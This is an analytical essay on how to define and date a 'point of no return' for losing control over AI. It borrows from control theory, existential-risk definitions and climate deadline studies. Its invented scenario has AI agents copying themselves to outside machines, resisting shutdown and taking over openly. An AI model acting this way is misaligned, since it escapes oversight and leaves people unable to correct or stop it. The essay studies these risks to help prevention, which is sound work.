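After a disaster, people might stop the harm, regain control of the AI systems and reopen every hospital, but use up their stockpiles and lose many of their experts in doing so. Everyone might then rely on one supplier where there used to be ten. Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation has always owed much of its resilience to variety, because different peoples and institutions tend to fail for unrelated reasons. A society that has lost this variety can function normally and still be less able to recover from another disaster.

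To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before the disaster there was a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover, or about 5 per cent over fifty years. If the disaster raises the annual chance to 1 per cent for fifty years, the total is about 40 per cent, an increase that would not show up in the hospital records.

An emergency manager would reasonably call this a recovery, since services are working again. Someone concerned with existential risk would say that humanity's prospects are still much worse than before the disaster. Under Bostrom's definition, the disaster was not itself an existential catastrophe, because nothing has been permanently lost so far and people could still bring the risk back down by restocking and retraining.

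### Recovery after centuries

The slowest recovery would follow a worldwide collapse. Suppose a conflict with AI systems destroys the data centres and most of the economy, the survivors live by farming, and their descendants rebuild an advanced civilisation three hundred years later. By then, the harm from the AI systems has long since stopped, and no systems are left to control. Working institutions have returned, although they are new ones.

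History gives some reason to think that survivors could rebuild civilisation. Farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world, so building a civilisation from very little doesn't seem to require a unique stroke of luck. Survivors would also have books and scrap metal, which the first city-builders lacked. But people have already dug up much of the coal and ore that was easiest to reach, and a changed climate might make farming harder. No past collapse brought down an industrial civilisation everywhere at once, so this evidence doesn't support a reliable estimate of the probability of recovery.

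The longer rebuilding takes, the greater the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe along the way. Even at the original 0.1 per cent a year, that chance would reach about 26 per cent over three centuries, and a scattered farming population might face a higher annual risk. If the AI systems had survived the collapse and opposed the rebuilding, the comparison with earlier civilisations would mean much less, because the people who built the first cities had no such opponent.

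If the descendants succeed and the new civilisation has prospects about as good as the old one's, Ord would not count the collapse as an existential catastrophe, since his definition sets no deadline for recovery. A delay of three centuries is short in a future that might last millions of years. But the ten or so generations who lived in between would have had little reason to call it a recovery, and a government planning for the next decade could treat the collapse as final for its purposes.

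## Testing whether recovery is still possible

Once recovery is defined, the most direct test is whether people can still achieve it. On this feasibility definition, the point of no return has passed when no available course of action leads to recovery. The farmers had not passed it, because recovery was possible throughout, even though their descendants took three hundred years to rebuild civilisation.

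### A definition from control theory

Control theory is the mathematics of systems that change on their own but that someone can also steer, such as an aircraft or a stock of fish. For AI, a state x would describe the whole situation at one moment, including where the AI systems are running and who commands the power stations. Some states are acceptable, for instance those in which humans can direct the systems or shut them down. Call the set of acceptable states A. The situation changes at a rate that depends on the current state and on the action u that people are taking:

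dx/dt = f(x, u)

A policy specifies an action for every future moment. The states from which people can recover are then

R = {x : at least one policy takes the situation from x into A in a finite time}

The point of no return is the moment when the situation leaves R. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, call R the "capture basin" of A and the states outside it "trenches."

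Nobody can cross this boundary back into R. If people could get from a state outside R to one inside it, they could then go on to A, so the first state would already have been in R. The word "finite" sets no deadline for reaching A.

R depends on the facts, but also on which states the analyst counts as recovery and which actions the analyst assumes people can take. Adding more of either can enlarge R but never shrink it. Two analysts with the same information can therefore disagree about whether the point of no return has passed because one of them counts more actions as available.

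### Five regions of the Earth system

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) developed this kind of test for the Earth system, meaning the planet's climate, ecosystems and human societies, in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*. They compare the Earth system to a boat on a river. The current carries the boat unless people row, and rowing stands for whatever humanity can do to change course, such as climate policy. In some stretches, the current is too strong to row against. Part of the river is sunny, meaning that living standards and the environment are acceptable, and the rest is dark.

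They sort the states into five regions according to where the boat can still go. The last column below adapts their scheme to control over AI.

| Region | What people can still do | For control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Reach a state that stays acceptable by itself | People can get to a situation in which AI systems stay safe without further effort |
| Downstream | Reach a state that stays acceptable only with continued effort | People can keep control, but only by supervising the systems for ever |
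| Eddies | Reach acceptable states again and again, without being able to stay | People keep regaining control and losing it |
| Abysses | At best, spend a limited time in acceptable states | People may be in control now, but will lose it for good whatever they do |
| Trenches | Nothing that leads to an acceptable state | People never regain control |

The boat can move down this list but never up, so there are four borders that it can never recross. Heitzig and colleagues' example of a downstream state is a "machine world", in which humanity controls nature down to the smallest detail. Life there could stay acceptable indefinitely, but people could never stop managing nature, because they would have changed the ecosystems irreversibly.

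The boundary of R, which surrounds the trenches, is the last of the four borders, and waiting until a system reaches it can be too late, as one of Heitzig and colleagues' models shows. In the model, companies can make the same product, such as electricity, with a dirty technology or a clean one. Each technology gets cheaper the more of it companies have already produced, so whichever is ahead takes over the market if nobody intervenes. A state is acceptable if dirty production is below a certain limit, and the only action is a subsidy that halves the cost of clean production. The subsidy can reverse a small lead by the dirty technology, but if the lead is too large, even a permanent subsidy fails. In some of the states where it fails, dirty production is still below the limit. These states, which belong to the abyss, look acceptable although the outcome is already settled.

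People could be in the same position with AI, still able to shut down every system but with no available policy that would let them keep that ability. They would still be in A, and therefore in R, but it would already be too late to prevent a permanent loss of control. The definition can account for this by requiring that people be able to reach a state from which they can *keep* the situation acceptable. Under this stricter definition, the eddies are also beyond the point of no return, even though people there repeatedly regain control.

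Another of the models shows how much depends on the available actions. It describes a population living off a forest, and economists first used it to explain the rise and fall of the society on Easter Island. Heitzig and colleagues set minimum levels for the population and the forest, and let people switch between their usual rate of harvesting and a higher one. With the same island and the same minimum levels, every state is an eddy if the higher rate is double the usual one, but every state lies in an abyss or a trench if it is only 40 per cent higher.

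If the analysis puts the world in an eddy, an abyss or a trench, Heitzig and colleagues suggest that one may repeat it with a less ambitious set of acceptable states. For example, people who could never again direct the world's AI systems might still be able to secure a region they ran themselves. They would have passed one point of no return, but not the later one after which they could no longer secure such a region.

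Recovery can also require going through a bad period. Heitzig and colleagues call a state a "lake" if people in it can either keep things acceptable through constant effort or accept a bad period in order to reach lasting safety. Kittel and colleagues add that some lakes have a deadline, after which only the constant effort remains possible. Month 18 of the invented example, when vital services depend on the agents, might be a lake with a deadline. People could switch the agents off and live without those services for a while, or keep everything running under close supervision until switching off no longer works. The second choice avoids immediate hardship, so people could pass the deadline without noticing.

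Heitzig and colleagues chose their examples for simplicity rather than realism. Their definitions are easier to apply to AI than their calculations, which require equations for how the situation changes and a complete list of the actions people can take.

### Almost nothing is strictly impossible

In a model with a fixed list of actions, there is a definite answer to whether recovery is possible. Greaves objects that in the real world, a future that was once possible might never become literally impossible. Her objection concerns one reading of Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On this reading, our potential is the value of the best future still possible. It can fall but never rise, and an existential catastrophe is a drastic fall.

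Her everyday example is skipping a party where you would have met someone. You could still meet that person some other way, so the life you could have had with them remains possible. Similarly, if humanity went extinct, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore it exactly. The best possible future would then be as good after extinction as before, so extinction would not count as an existential catastrophe. By the same reasoning, no state would lie outside R, and humans could never pass a point of no return.

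Greaves's second case doesn't depend on quantum fluctuations. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. There is about a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it. If humanity's potential means the best future still possible, the takeover has hardly changed it. Greaves thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe. If the regime were overthrown, she suggests, we could say that an existential catastrophe had happened and that equally enormous good fortune had followed it.

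This objection is strong against using bare possibility to measure how much humanity has lost, but weaker against using it to decide whether to keep trying. The regime's opponents need to know that a way to overthrow it exists, so telling them "the point of no return has not passed" would be true and useful. Telling the same thing to someone who wanted to know how much had been lost in the takeover would badly mislead them.

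Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* uses "point of no return" for the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. One reader replied that, on an extreme view of what people could feasibly do, there is basically no such day, because somebody could always type in the source code of an AI that would put everything right.

This example is more awkward than the quantum fluctuation because anyone with a keyboard is physically able to press the right keys in the right order. They just don't know the order and have no realistic chance of guessing it. If only one program of a thousand characters would work, and each character could be any of a hundred, a random attempt would have a 1 in 10^2000 chance of succeeding. So a useful feasibility test has to exclude some actions that people are physically able to take.

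### Counting only the actions that are open

One fix is to count only the actions people could really take. An action can be physically, technically or politically possible, and the date of the point of no return depends on which kind of possibility we require.

If actions only have to be physically possible, the typist's program counts and the point of no return never passes. It is more sensible to require that they be technically possible, meaning that people know how to carry them out, or could find out in time, and have the tools they need. Another reader of Kokotajlo's post made a similar point with a falling ball and a net that can only stop balls below a certain momentum. If a one-kilogram ball is falling freely and the net can stop a momentum of 20 kilogram metres per second, the last chance to catch it comes about two seconds into the fall. A net twice as strong allows about four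 seconds. We therefore can't say when it becomes too late to stop the ball without specifying which net is available.

Technical limits can change, however. Suppose that in month 24 nobody knows how to disable the agents' data centres, but an engineer finds a method in month 26. Recovery was still possible in month 24 because the method could still be discovered, so anyone who said then that humans had passed the point of no return was wrong. Applying the test properly therefore requires predicting what people will invent, which is already hard and is harder when AI systems may be trying to stop them.

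A plan can also be technically possible but too fragile to rely on. Heitzig and colleagues guard against this by counting a state as reachable only if small disturbances along the way can't put it out of reach. Kittel and colleagues drop this condition and say that the difference usually doesn't matter when a computer estimates the regions of a particular model. It might matter a great deal for an emergency plan. For example, a plan that fails unless teams in forty countries all cut the power in the same minute would count as a way back under the ordinary definition of reachability, but not under the stricter one.

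Political limits are the hardest to handle. Switching off a national power grid for a month is technically possible, but perhaps no government would agree to it. An outside analyst may reasonably rule out the option for that reason. If the government itself did so, its reasoning would be circular, because it would be treating its own refusal as evidence that it had no choice. It can treat other governments' likely refusal as a limit, but only to the extent that it couldn't persuade them.

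Greaves argues that any distinction between realistic and merely theoretical possibilities has to depend on how probable they are. That seems right, but "probable" could mean two things here. A rescue plan might have a 60 per cent chance of working if people try it, but only a 5 per cent chance of being tried. Whether the plan counts as realistic depends on which figure we use. A test of what people can do should use the first, because the second depends on what they will choose.

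### Assuming that humanity acts as well as it can

Ord has also considered a definition that uses only the first kind of probability. Under it, humanity's potential is the expected value of its future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. The best-response chance in the invented example applies the same idea to control. Ord's definition deals with the quantum fluctuation, which is so improbable that it adds almost nothing to the expected value. It also deals with the 1 per cent dictatorship, provided that the regime's opponents would still have only about a 1 per cent chance if everyone did their best.

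Greaves thinks this condition fails in the cases that matter. Many scenarios, such as her example of permanent global dictatorship, worry people because nobody expects humanity to act nearly as well as it could. If we assume that humanity follows the best possible policy, we rule these scenarios out. A dictatorship would end under that policy, because the dictator, who is also part of humanity, would resign, or the millions of soldiers and officials he depends on would all stop obeying him at once.

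The objection is weaker when a misaligned AI system has taken over. The test assumes that all humans do their best, but this doesn't stop the system from resisting. If it controls the data centres and can defend them, humans may fail even with perfect cooperation, and the best-response chance will correctly be low. The objection is much stronger when humans are the obstacle, either because a small group has used AI to seize power or because most people don't want to switch the systems off.

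### Hard and soft points of no return

In an online discussion in late 2025, one writer on AI risk distinguished two points of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people no longer want to turn them off, perhaps because the economy and the armed forces depend on them, or because people have fallen in love with them. The writer thought the soft point would probably come first and would be about as difficult to recover from.

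A mild version of this reluctance had already appeared in 2025. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying customers because so many users liked it. Nothing technical prevented the company from leaving it switched off.

Another participant objected that it is odd to speak of "no return" when political will comes and goes. Governments that don't want to restrict AI this year may want to in five years. For example, the leader of a nuclear power might decide that the most advanced AI had to be stopped and threaten war over it, or voters who had lost their jobs to AI might elect a government that opposed it. He found none of the scenarios he could imagine pleasant and didn't claim that they would work. The first writer replied that the soft point has passed only when AI has captured institutions so thoroughly that nobody has an independent will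 left to govern, which is more lasting than a lack of interest.

Under the feasibility definition, the objection is correct about ordinary reluctance, because a way back exists as long as people could switch the systems off if they chose to. The reply concerns a different situation, in which people can no longer choose. This resembles losing the ability to set goals, which Chin and colleagues count as a loss of control in its own right. An inability to choose is harder to detect than a defended data centre, because a society that can no longer decide to give up its AI systems may behave exactly like one that has freely decided to keep them.

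Even temporary reluctance to act can lead to a permanent loss if it lasts until the systems can prevent a shutdown. Suppose the will to act has a 20 per cent chance of returning each year. The chance that it returns within ten years is 89 per cent, but if the hard point is three years away, the chance that it returns in time is only 49 per cent. How much a soft point matters therefore depends largely on how soon a hard one would follow.

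### Applying the test to the example

In the invented example, humans still have a 1 per cent chance of recovering if they respond as well as possible, even during the open takeover in month 30. Recovery never becomes impossible, so under the strict test they never pass the point of no return.

Dating the point of no return requires choosing the smallest chance of recovery that still counts as a way back. If the minimum is 5 per cent, the date is month 30, because the chance of recovery under the best response is 10 per cent in month 24 and 1 per cent in month 30. A minimum of 20 per cent would move the date to month 24, and 60 per cent would move it to month 18. The feasibility definition gives no reason to prefer any of these minimums.

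The best-response chances also depend on which actions count as available. If these included typing a program that nobody knows how to write, the figure would be close to 100 per cent in every row. The figures make sense only if people are limited to what they know or could discover in time. They also assume that everyone cooperates, so they leave out political limits. In month 12, the 80 per cent chance might depend on a shutdown that no government would accept. An analyst who excluded the shutdown would get a lower figure and perhaps an earlier date.

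With the 5 per cent minimum, the point of no return falls in the same row as the open takeover, which is too late to serve as a warning. The best-response chance, meaning the chance of recovery if people work together, is more useful before then. In month 18 it is still 50 per cent.

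## Testing how likely recovery is

The best-response chance assumes that everyone cooperates, but people who depend on the agents for vital services probably won't. The probability definition drops this assumption and places the point of no return where the chance of recovery, given what people are likely to do, falls below a stated level. In the invented example, that chance is the expected chance.

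The two tests can disagree about the same plan. If only the rescue plan could work, and it has a 5 per cent chance of being tried and a 60 per cent chance of success if tried, the chance of recovery is 3 per cent. With a minimum of 5 per cent, the point of no return has passed under the probability definition but not under the feasibility definition.

The probability of recovery can also rise after it has fallen, but once recovery becomes impossible, it stays impossible. In month 26, the engineer discovered a way to disable the agents' data centres. Under the feasibility definition, this showed that the point of no return had not passed by month 24. Under the probability definition, it may have passed by then, because the 1 per cent chance of recovery in month 24 already allowed for somebody making such a discovery.

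A forecaster who treats a catastrophe as unrecoverable when the chance of recovery is below 5 per cent should therefore still expect some recoveries, in nearly one in twenty of the cases just under that level. But the forecast should rarely rise far. If the forecaster's probabilities are consistent, a 5 per cent chance of recovery has at most a one in ten probability of ever rising to 50 per cent, because otherwise the average of its possible later values would be more than 5 per cent.

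### Losing most of the expected value

A fuller version of the test also measures how much people would lose without recovery and how good their prospects were to begin with, which the chance of recovery doesn't show. Cotton-Barratt and Ord developed it in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) to deal with two imaginary regimes.

In one hypothetical case, a regime takes over the Earth, makes rebellion impossible and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe. It is less clear about a second case, in which the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. Denying that this takeover is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, since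 people have the same reasons to prevent it as the first. But if people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent, so it seems odd to have called the takeover an existential catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. "Value" means whatever we care about.

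Under this definition, one regime can cause two existential catastrophes. Suppose that a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 2 per cent. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 2. If the regime later makes escape impossible, expected value falls from 2 to 0, which is a much smaller loss but removes all the value that remained.

An analyst who measures each loss against the expected value that remained just before it can miss a gradual decline. Ten successive events that each destroy a quarter of the remaining expected value leave less than 6 per cent of the original, yet none of the ten destroys a large fraction of what remained. To capture such a decline, the analyst has to treat it as one long event or measure the loss from a fixed starting date.

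### Greaves's condition

Greaves states the definition as an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p(· | C)] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p(· | X)])

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the value of the future, which differs from one possible future to another.
- p is the set of probabilities that a particular evaluator gives to the possible futures at a particular time.
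- E[V, p] is the expected value of the future under those probabilities.
- C is the event in question, and p(· | C) is the set of probabilities after assuming that C happens.
- X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity.
- α is a fraction below 1 that specifies how large the loss must be.

The left side is the expected value lost if C happens. The bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100, extinction would reduce it to 0, and a particular takeover would reduce it to 8. The takeover would destroy 92 per cent of the value that extinction would, so it counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 90 per cent but not if α is 95 per cent.

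Greaves compares the loss with extinction because a scale of value has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every figure in the takeover example gives 1,100, 1,000 and 1,008, and the loss is still 92 out of 100.

The comparison only works if extinction is enormously bad, which Greaves assumes for simplicity. Some people reject this, for example because they think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. If extinction is only slightly bad, the right side of the inequality is close to zero, and quite minor misfortunes count as existential catastrophes. Greaves says that people with such views would need a different benchmark.

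*Democratising Risk* objects more broadly that any definition based on lost value ties the field to one group's values. It argues that researchers should study these risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. One response is to replace value with a descriptive substitute, such as whether humans keep control, so that people with different values can agree on what they are estimating. They may still disagree about whether control is what matters, and Greaves points out that choosing a substitute draws on the chooser's values and beliefs about the world.

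### Judging by outcomes or by prospects

Under Greaves's inequality, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on the prospects at the time. The alternative is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that actually leads to the loss of a large fraction of the future's value.

The two approaches describe an unlikely escape differently. Suppose the regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling does fall after twenty years, and civilisation then flourishes. The takeover was not an existential catastrophe if we judge it by its outcome, and people who called it one made an understandable mistake. It was one if we judge it by the prospects at the time, and the regime's fall was then what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases expected value. (Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.)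 Greaves finds the second description natural because it captures both that the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to prevent and that its effects turned out far milder than anyone had reason to expect.

In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one reader asked for past examples and another suggested the eruption of the Toba supervolcano. He said that only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans had survived it, though researchers dispute that the eruption did so much damage. Someone replied that, "looking around" at the world today, they weren't sure the eruption had destroyed most expected value. Today's world is evidence about the outcome, but if only a thousand couples remained, an observer at the time might reasonably have thought that most of humanity's prospects were gone.

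Judging by outcomes can also make an ordinary act count as an existential catastrophe. In an example from Greaves, helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who is later born and, through a chain of events nobody could have predicted, leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. Greaves thinks this classification may be acceptable, because it doesn't follow that anyone should have tried to prevent the act. Refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster. One could require the chain of causes to be reasonably predictable, but that is close to judging by prospects.

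Judging the point of no return by outcomes means that a single recovery, however improbable, shows that the point had not passed. Nobody could then apply the test until the outcome was known. A government deciding in month 18 whether to attempt a shutdown can only use the chance of recovery. Defining the point by that chance makes for some awkward language, since people will occasionally return from beyond a point of no return. Stating the probability avoids most of the confusion. For example, "the chance of recovery fell below 5 per cent in month 24" remains true even if humans regain control in month 40.

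### Discovering a catastrophe and causing one

A prospects-based test has to distinguish an event that makes the future worse from one that only reveals how bad it already was. Greaves uses her secret lock-in case to show that the inequality as written fails to do this. In that case, AI has made a worldwide dictatorship permanent, but only the regime's inner circle knows. The problem arises when the public finds out, because intuitively the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery is only bad news about it.

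An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Before the discovery, the public's evidence supports a 20 per cent chance that the regime is permanent. A permanent regime is as bad as extinction and is worth 0, while a regime that the resistance will overthrow leads to a future worth 100, so the expected value is 80. Strong evidence of permanence has a 50 per cent chance of coming out if the regime is permanent, and equally strong but misleading evidence has a 1 per cent chance of coming out if it isn't.

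The expression p(· | C) means conditioning on C, which is discarding every possibility in which C doesn't happen and scaling up the rest. If C is the discovery, two possibilities remain. Either the regime is permanent and the evidence comes out, which had a probability of 10 per cent, or the regime is vulnerable and misleading evidence comes out, which had a probability of 0.8 per cent. After scaling up, the probability of permanence is about 93 per cent, and expected value drops from 80 to about 7. This loss is 91 per cent of the loss from extinction, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe even when α is 90 per cent, although it doesn't change the regime.

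Greaves would replace conditioning with counterfactual imaging. The evaluator keeps every possibility, including those without a discovery, and asks what would happen in each if the evidence came out, given everything that had already happened. The evidence would not change whether the regime is permanent, and if the regime is vulnerable, the evidence would be misleading. The discovery therefore leaves the probability of permanence at 20 per cent and the expected value at 80.

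The same distinction appears in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. You can take only a closed box, or take it along with a second box containing a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the fortune is there, but your choice doesn't cause it to be there.

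Imaging still counts any harm the news itself does. If the resistance disbanded on hearing that the regime was permanent, publishing misleading evidence would destroy a real chance of overthrowing it, so its expected value under imaging would fall. False news that the point of no return has passed could therefore itself be a catastrophe.

Greaves thinks one could reasonably accept that the discovery is a catastrophe. Accepting this wouldn't lead anyone to waste effort preventing the discovery, because investigating less would make good news less likely as well as bad news. But the difference between prospects getting worse and someone discovering it matters when dating a point of no return. Suppose that agents copy themselves to outside machines in month 12 and the lab finds out in month 15. A forecaster's estimate drops in month 15, but the prospects got worse in month 12. An analyst who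 only looks for the date on which published estimates fell will tend to find the date of a report instead of the date on which prospects got worse.

### The evidence available and the objective chances

The probabilities in Greaves's inequality are evidential, meaning they measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion, so they depend on who has the evidence and when. Before month 15, the copies could be discovered only from the agents' own logs, if at all, and the lab and the public could both reasonably think that humans were still likely to keep control. This dependence also creates a problem for events that are already known. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, then assuming in 2023 that the takeover happened changes no probabilities and so doesn't reduce expected value. The obvious remedy is to use the probabilities from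 just before the takeover.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind instead. In Greaves's version, an existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if the expected value based on objective chances is much lower at the later date than at the earlier one. This handles the secret lock-in without imaging, because the takeover lowers the objective chance of freedom whether or not anyone knows about it, and discovering it doesn't lower that chance further.

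But it isn't clear what these objective chances are. If the laws of physics fix everything that happens, the actual future has a chance of 1 at every moment, and no event reduces expected value. Greaves therefore considers chances based on less detailed descriptions of the world. We say, for example, that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, even if physics determines how each toss lands. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and he could have been right in a similar sense.

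The difficulty is choosing how much detail to include when describing the situation. If the description covers only governments and companies, humans in month 12 might have a 35 per cent chance of recovery. A description that included the agents' exact code might show that they will certainly ignore the only shutdown command anyone is going to send. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication, though she thinks a reasonable person could choose otherwise. In practice forecasters have only evidence to go on, so they should state whose evidence a probability is based on and what date it applies to, and revise it if later evidence shows that the situation on that date was different from what they thought.

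### A worked calculation from climate science

Climate researchers have used a definition based on probability to calculate dates for the point of no return. An early paper, *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017), started from the same control theory that Heitzig and colleagues used for their five regions. Van Zalinge and colleagues noted that mapping such regions becomes laborious when a model has more than two variables, so they instead estimated the probability that the temperature would be in a safe range. They placed the point of no return at the first year in which even the steepest available cut in greenhouse gases would fail to raise that probability to a chosen level by 2100.

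In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) calculated the latest year in which the world could start a given programme of emission cuts and still have a 67 per cent chance of being below a Paris Agreement temperature target in 2100. That year depends on the target, the required probability and how quickly emissions are cut.

The probabilities come from a simple model that converts emissions into carbon dioxide concentrations and then into temperatures. The temperature part is fitted to simulations from CMIP5, an international comparison of climate models, with each simulation treated as an equally likely course for the real climate. Random fluctuations in the model reproduce the spread between the simulations. Emissions grow by 1 per cent a year until the programme starts, and then renewable energy replaces fossil fuels at a fixed speed. The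 model is run many times for each starting year, and the probability is the share of runs in which warming in 2100 stays below the target.

The table gives their dates for the 2°C target, without any technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air.

| Speed of action | 50% chance | 67% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable share rises by 2 percentage points a year | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
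| Renewable share rises by 5 percentage points a year | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| All energy becomes renewable at once | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

The faster of the two gradual programmes can start ten years later than the slower one at every level of probability. Requiring a 95 per cent chance instead of 67 per cent makes each deadline 13 years earlier. For the 1.5°C target, the slower programme had to start in 2018, the year of publication, to have a 67 per cent chance. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide later in the century would move the 2035 deadline to 2042.

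These points of no return are less final than they sound. After 2035, the slower programme can no longer meet the 2°C target with the chosen level of confidence, but it still has a 47 per cent chance of doing so if it starts in 2040. The world could also switch to the faster programme, which has a 67 per cent chance if it starts by 2045.

Each probability assumes that the world carries out the programme, so it is closer to a best-response chance with a restricted set of actions than to an expected chance. If there were a 30 per cent chance that governments would start the slower programme in 2035, and no other way of meeting the target, the expected chance in 2035 would be 20 per cent rather than 67. A point of no return based on what governments were likely to do could therefore come much earlier than any date in the table.

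Aengenheyster and colleagues say their dates may be slightly too late. They account for gases other than carbon dioxide only by a simple scaling, and they allow temperatures to exceed the target temporarily before 2100. They also tested how much the dates depend on the model's parameters. Small changes to most parameters moved a date by four years or less, but changing the one that scales the warming effect of greenhouse gases moved one date by eight years.

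### Why nobody has done this for AI

The climate calculation depends on keeping a measurable quantity, temperature, within limits. Control over AI has no equivalent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and society's capacity to control them, but acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure. They treat the gap as conceptual shorthand and give no numerical probability of extinction. They also note that even a growing gap wouldn't establish that control was inadequate, since existing safeguards might still have a sufficient margin. If Chin and colleagues are right that recovery requires working systems at every relevant level, a single measure might not be enough.

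Researchers also have no outcomes to fit a model to. Climate scientists haven't observed the climate of 2100 either, but their models rest on well-tested physics and can be compared with more than a century of temperature records. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a score meant to predict loss of control. Because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, the paper tests the score on simulated scenarios in contained environments, such as models pursuing hidden aims or several systems working together to get around restrictions. A score that predicted these failures well would be useful for prevention, but it would not show how often people regain control of agents that have already spread through an economy. The real accidents that Barrett and colleagues studied don't show this either, because they involved control systems with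 an AI component, not a general loss of control over advanced AI.

Climate researchers can also describe an action by a single number, such as the yearly rise in the share of renewable energy. For AI, the actions would include shutdowns that nobody has tried on this scale, and AI systems, unlike the atmosphere, may adapt to defeat them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends trying to estimate the probability that each of the most promising control strategies would succeed. Such estimates would be a step towards a table like the one for climate. The same document reports that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

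For now, the probabilities have to come from forecasters' judgement. The definition is still useful, but a precise date for the point of no return is misleading unless the forecaster also gives a range.

### Applying the test to the example

In the invented example, a future counts as 1 if humans keep or regain control and 0 if they don't, the same as extinction. This score is a descriptive substitute for value, so the expected value is the expected chance that humans keep or regain control.

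| Month | Expected chance (%) | Loss of expected value since month 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 25 |
| 12 | 35 | 56 |
| 18 | 10 | 87.5 |
| 24 | 1 | 98.75 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 99.9 |

If the stated level is 5 per cent, the point of no return based on the expected chance of recovery is month 24, when that chance falls to 1 per cent. Based on the best-response chance, it was month 30 with the same level. In the six months between, people could still have recovered but almost certainly weren't going to.

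The expected-value test puts the point of no return at month 12 if α is 50 per cent and at month 24 if α is 90 per cent. In this simplified example, it is equivalent to the plain probability test with a threshold that depends on the starting chance. Humans start with an 80 per cent chance, so the threshold is 40 per cent if α is 50 per cent and 8 per cent if α is 90 per cent. If they had started with a 20 per cent chance, an α of 90 per cent would require a fall below 2 per cent.

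The chosen date also depends on when the analysis starts. An analyst who began in month 12, with the expected chance already down to 35 per cent, would find a loss of 71 per cent by month 18 and so would choose month 18 instead of month 12 for an α of 50 per cent. Small errors in the estimates can also move the date. Measured from the original starting date, the loss in month 18 is 87.5 per cent, based on an expected chance of 10 per cent. Few forecasters could reliably tell that from a 7 per cent chance, but if the true figure were 7 per cent, the loss would be 91 per cent and the date for an α of 90 per cent would move from month 24 to month 18.

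Counting lost control as 0 is also a strong assumption. A future without human control could be worth half as much as one with it, for example if people lived comfortably or the AI systems' own lives had value. The expected value would then start at 0.9 and never fall below 0.5, a loss of at most about 44 per cent. With α at 50 per cent, nothing in the table would count as an existential catastrophe, even though by month 30 people have only one chance in a thousand of regaining control.

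## Testing what a decision can still change

A forecast that humans have a 10 per cent chance of keeping control doesn't show whether trying harder would help. The chance might be 10 per cent whatever anyone does, or it might be that low only because people will probably respond badly. In month 18 of the invented example, the expected chance is 10 per cent but the best-response chance is 50 per cent, so people's decisions still matter a great deal. The third definition of the point of no return is based on the difference between these two chances.

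### Kokotajlo's definition and three examples

In an October 2020 essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, Kokotajlo defined the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before AI systems govern anyone.

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* was written mainly with career planning in mind. If a student believes there is a 40 per cent chance that the point of no return will come within six years, a doctorate that leads to useful research only after six years has at least a 40 per cent chance of being useful too late. A job that contributes from next year probably won't be too late. According to a later addition to the paper, such a decision should also allow for nuclear war and pandemics, which could end people's influence even if AI played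 no part.

Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could be too late before a takeover. In one, a lab has built an AI agent more capable than humans and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it (give it the goals its developers intend). Competitors will soon build their own, and there isn't time to persuade them of the danger. Once they deploy their agents, the lab can oppose them only with its own misaligned one. Kokotajlo considers it too late at that stage, even if the agents take years to conquer the world.

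In another example, much weaker AI systems spread through the economy and begin to speed up progress. Their capabilities improve faster than safety techniques, and companies make so much money from them that political opposition blocks any slowdown. The people who want a slowdown wish they had built a political movement earlier, when it would have met less resistance.

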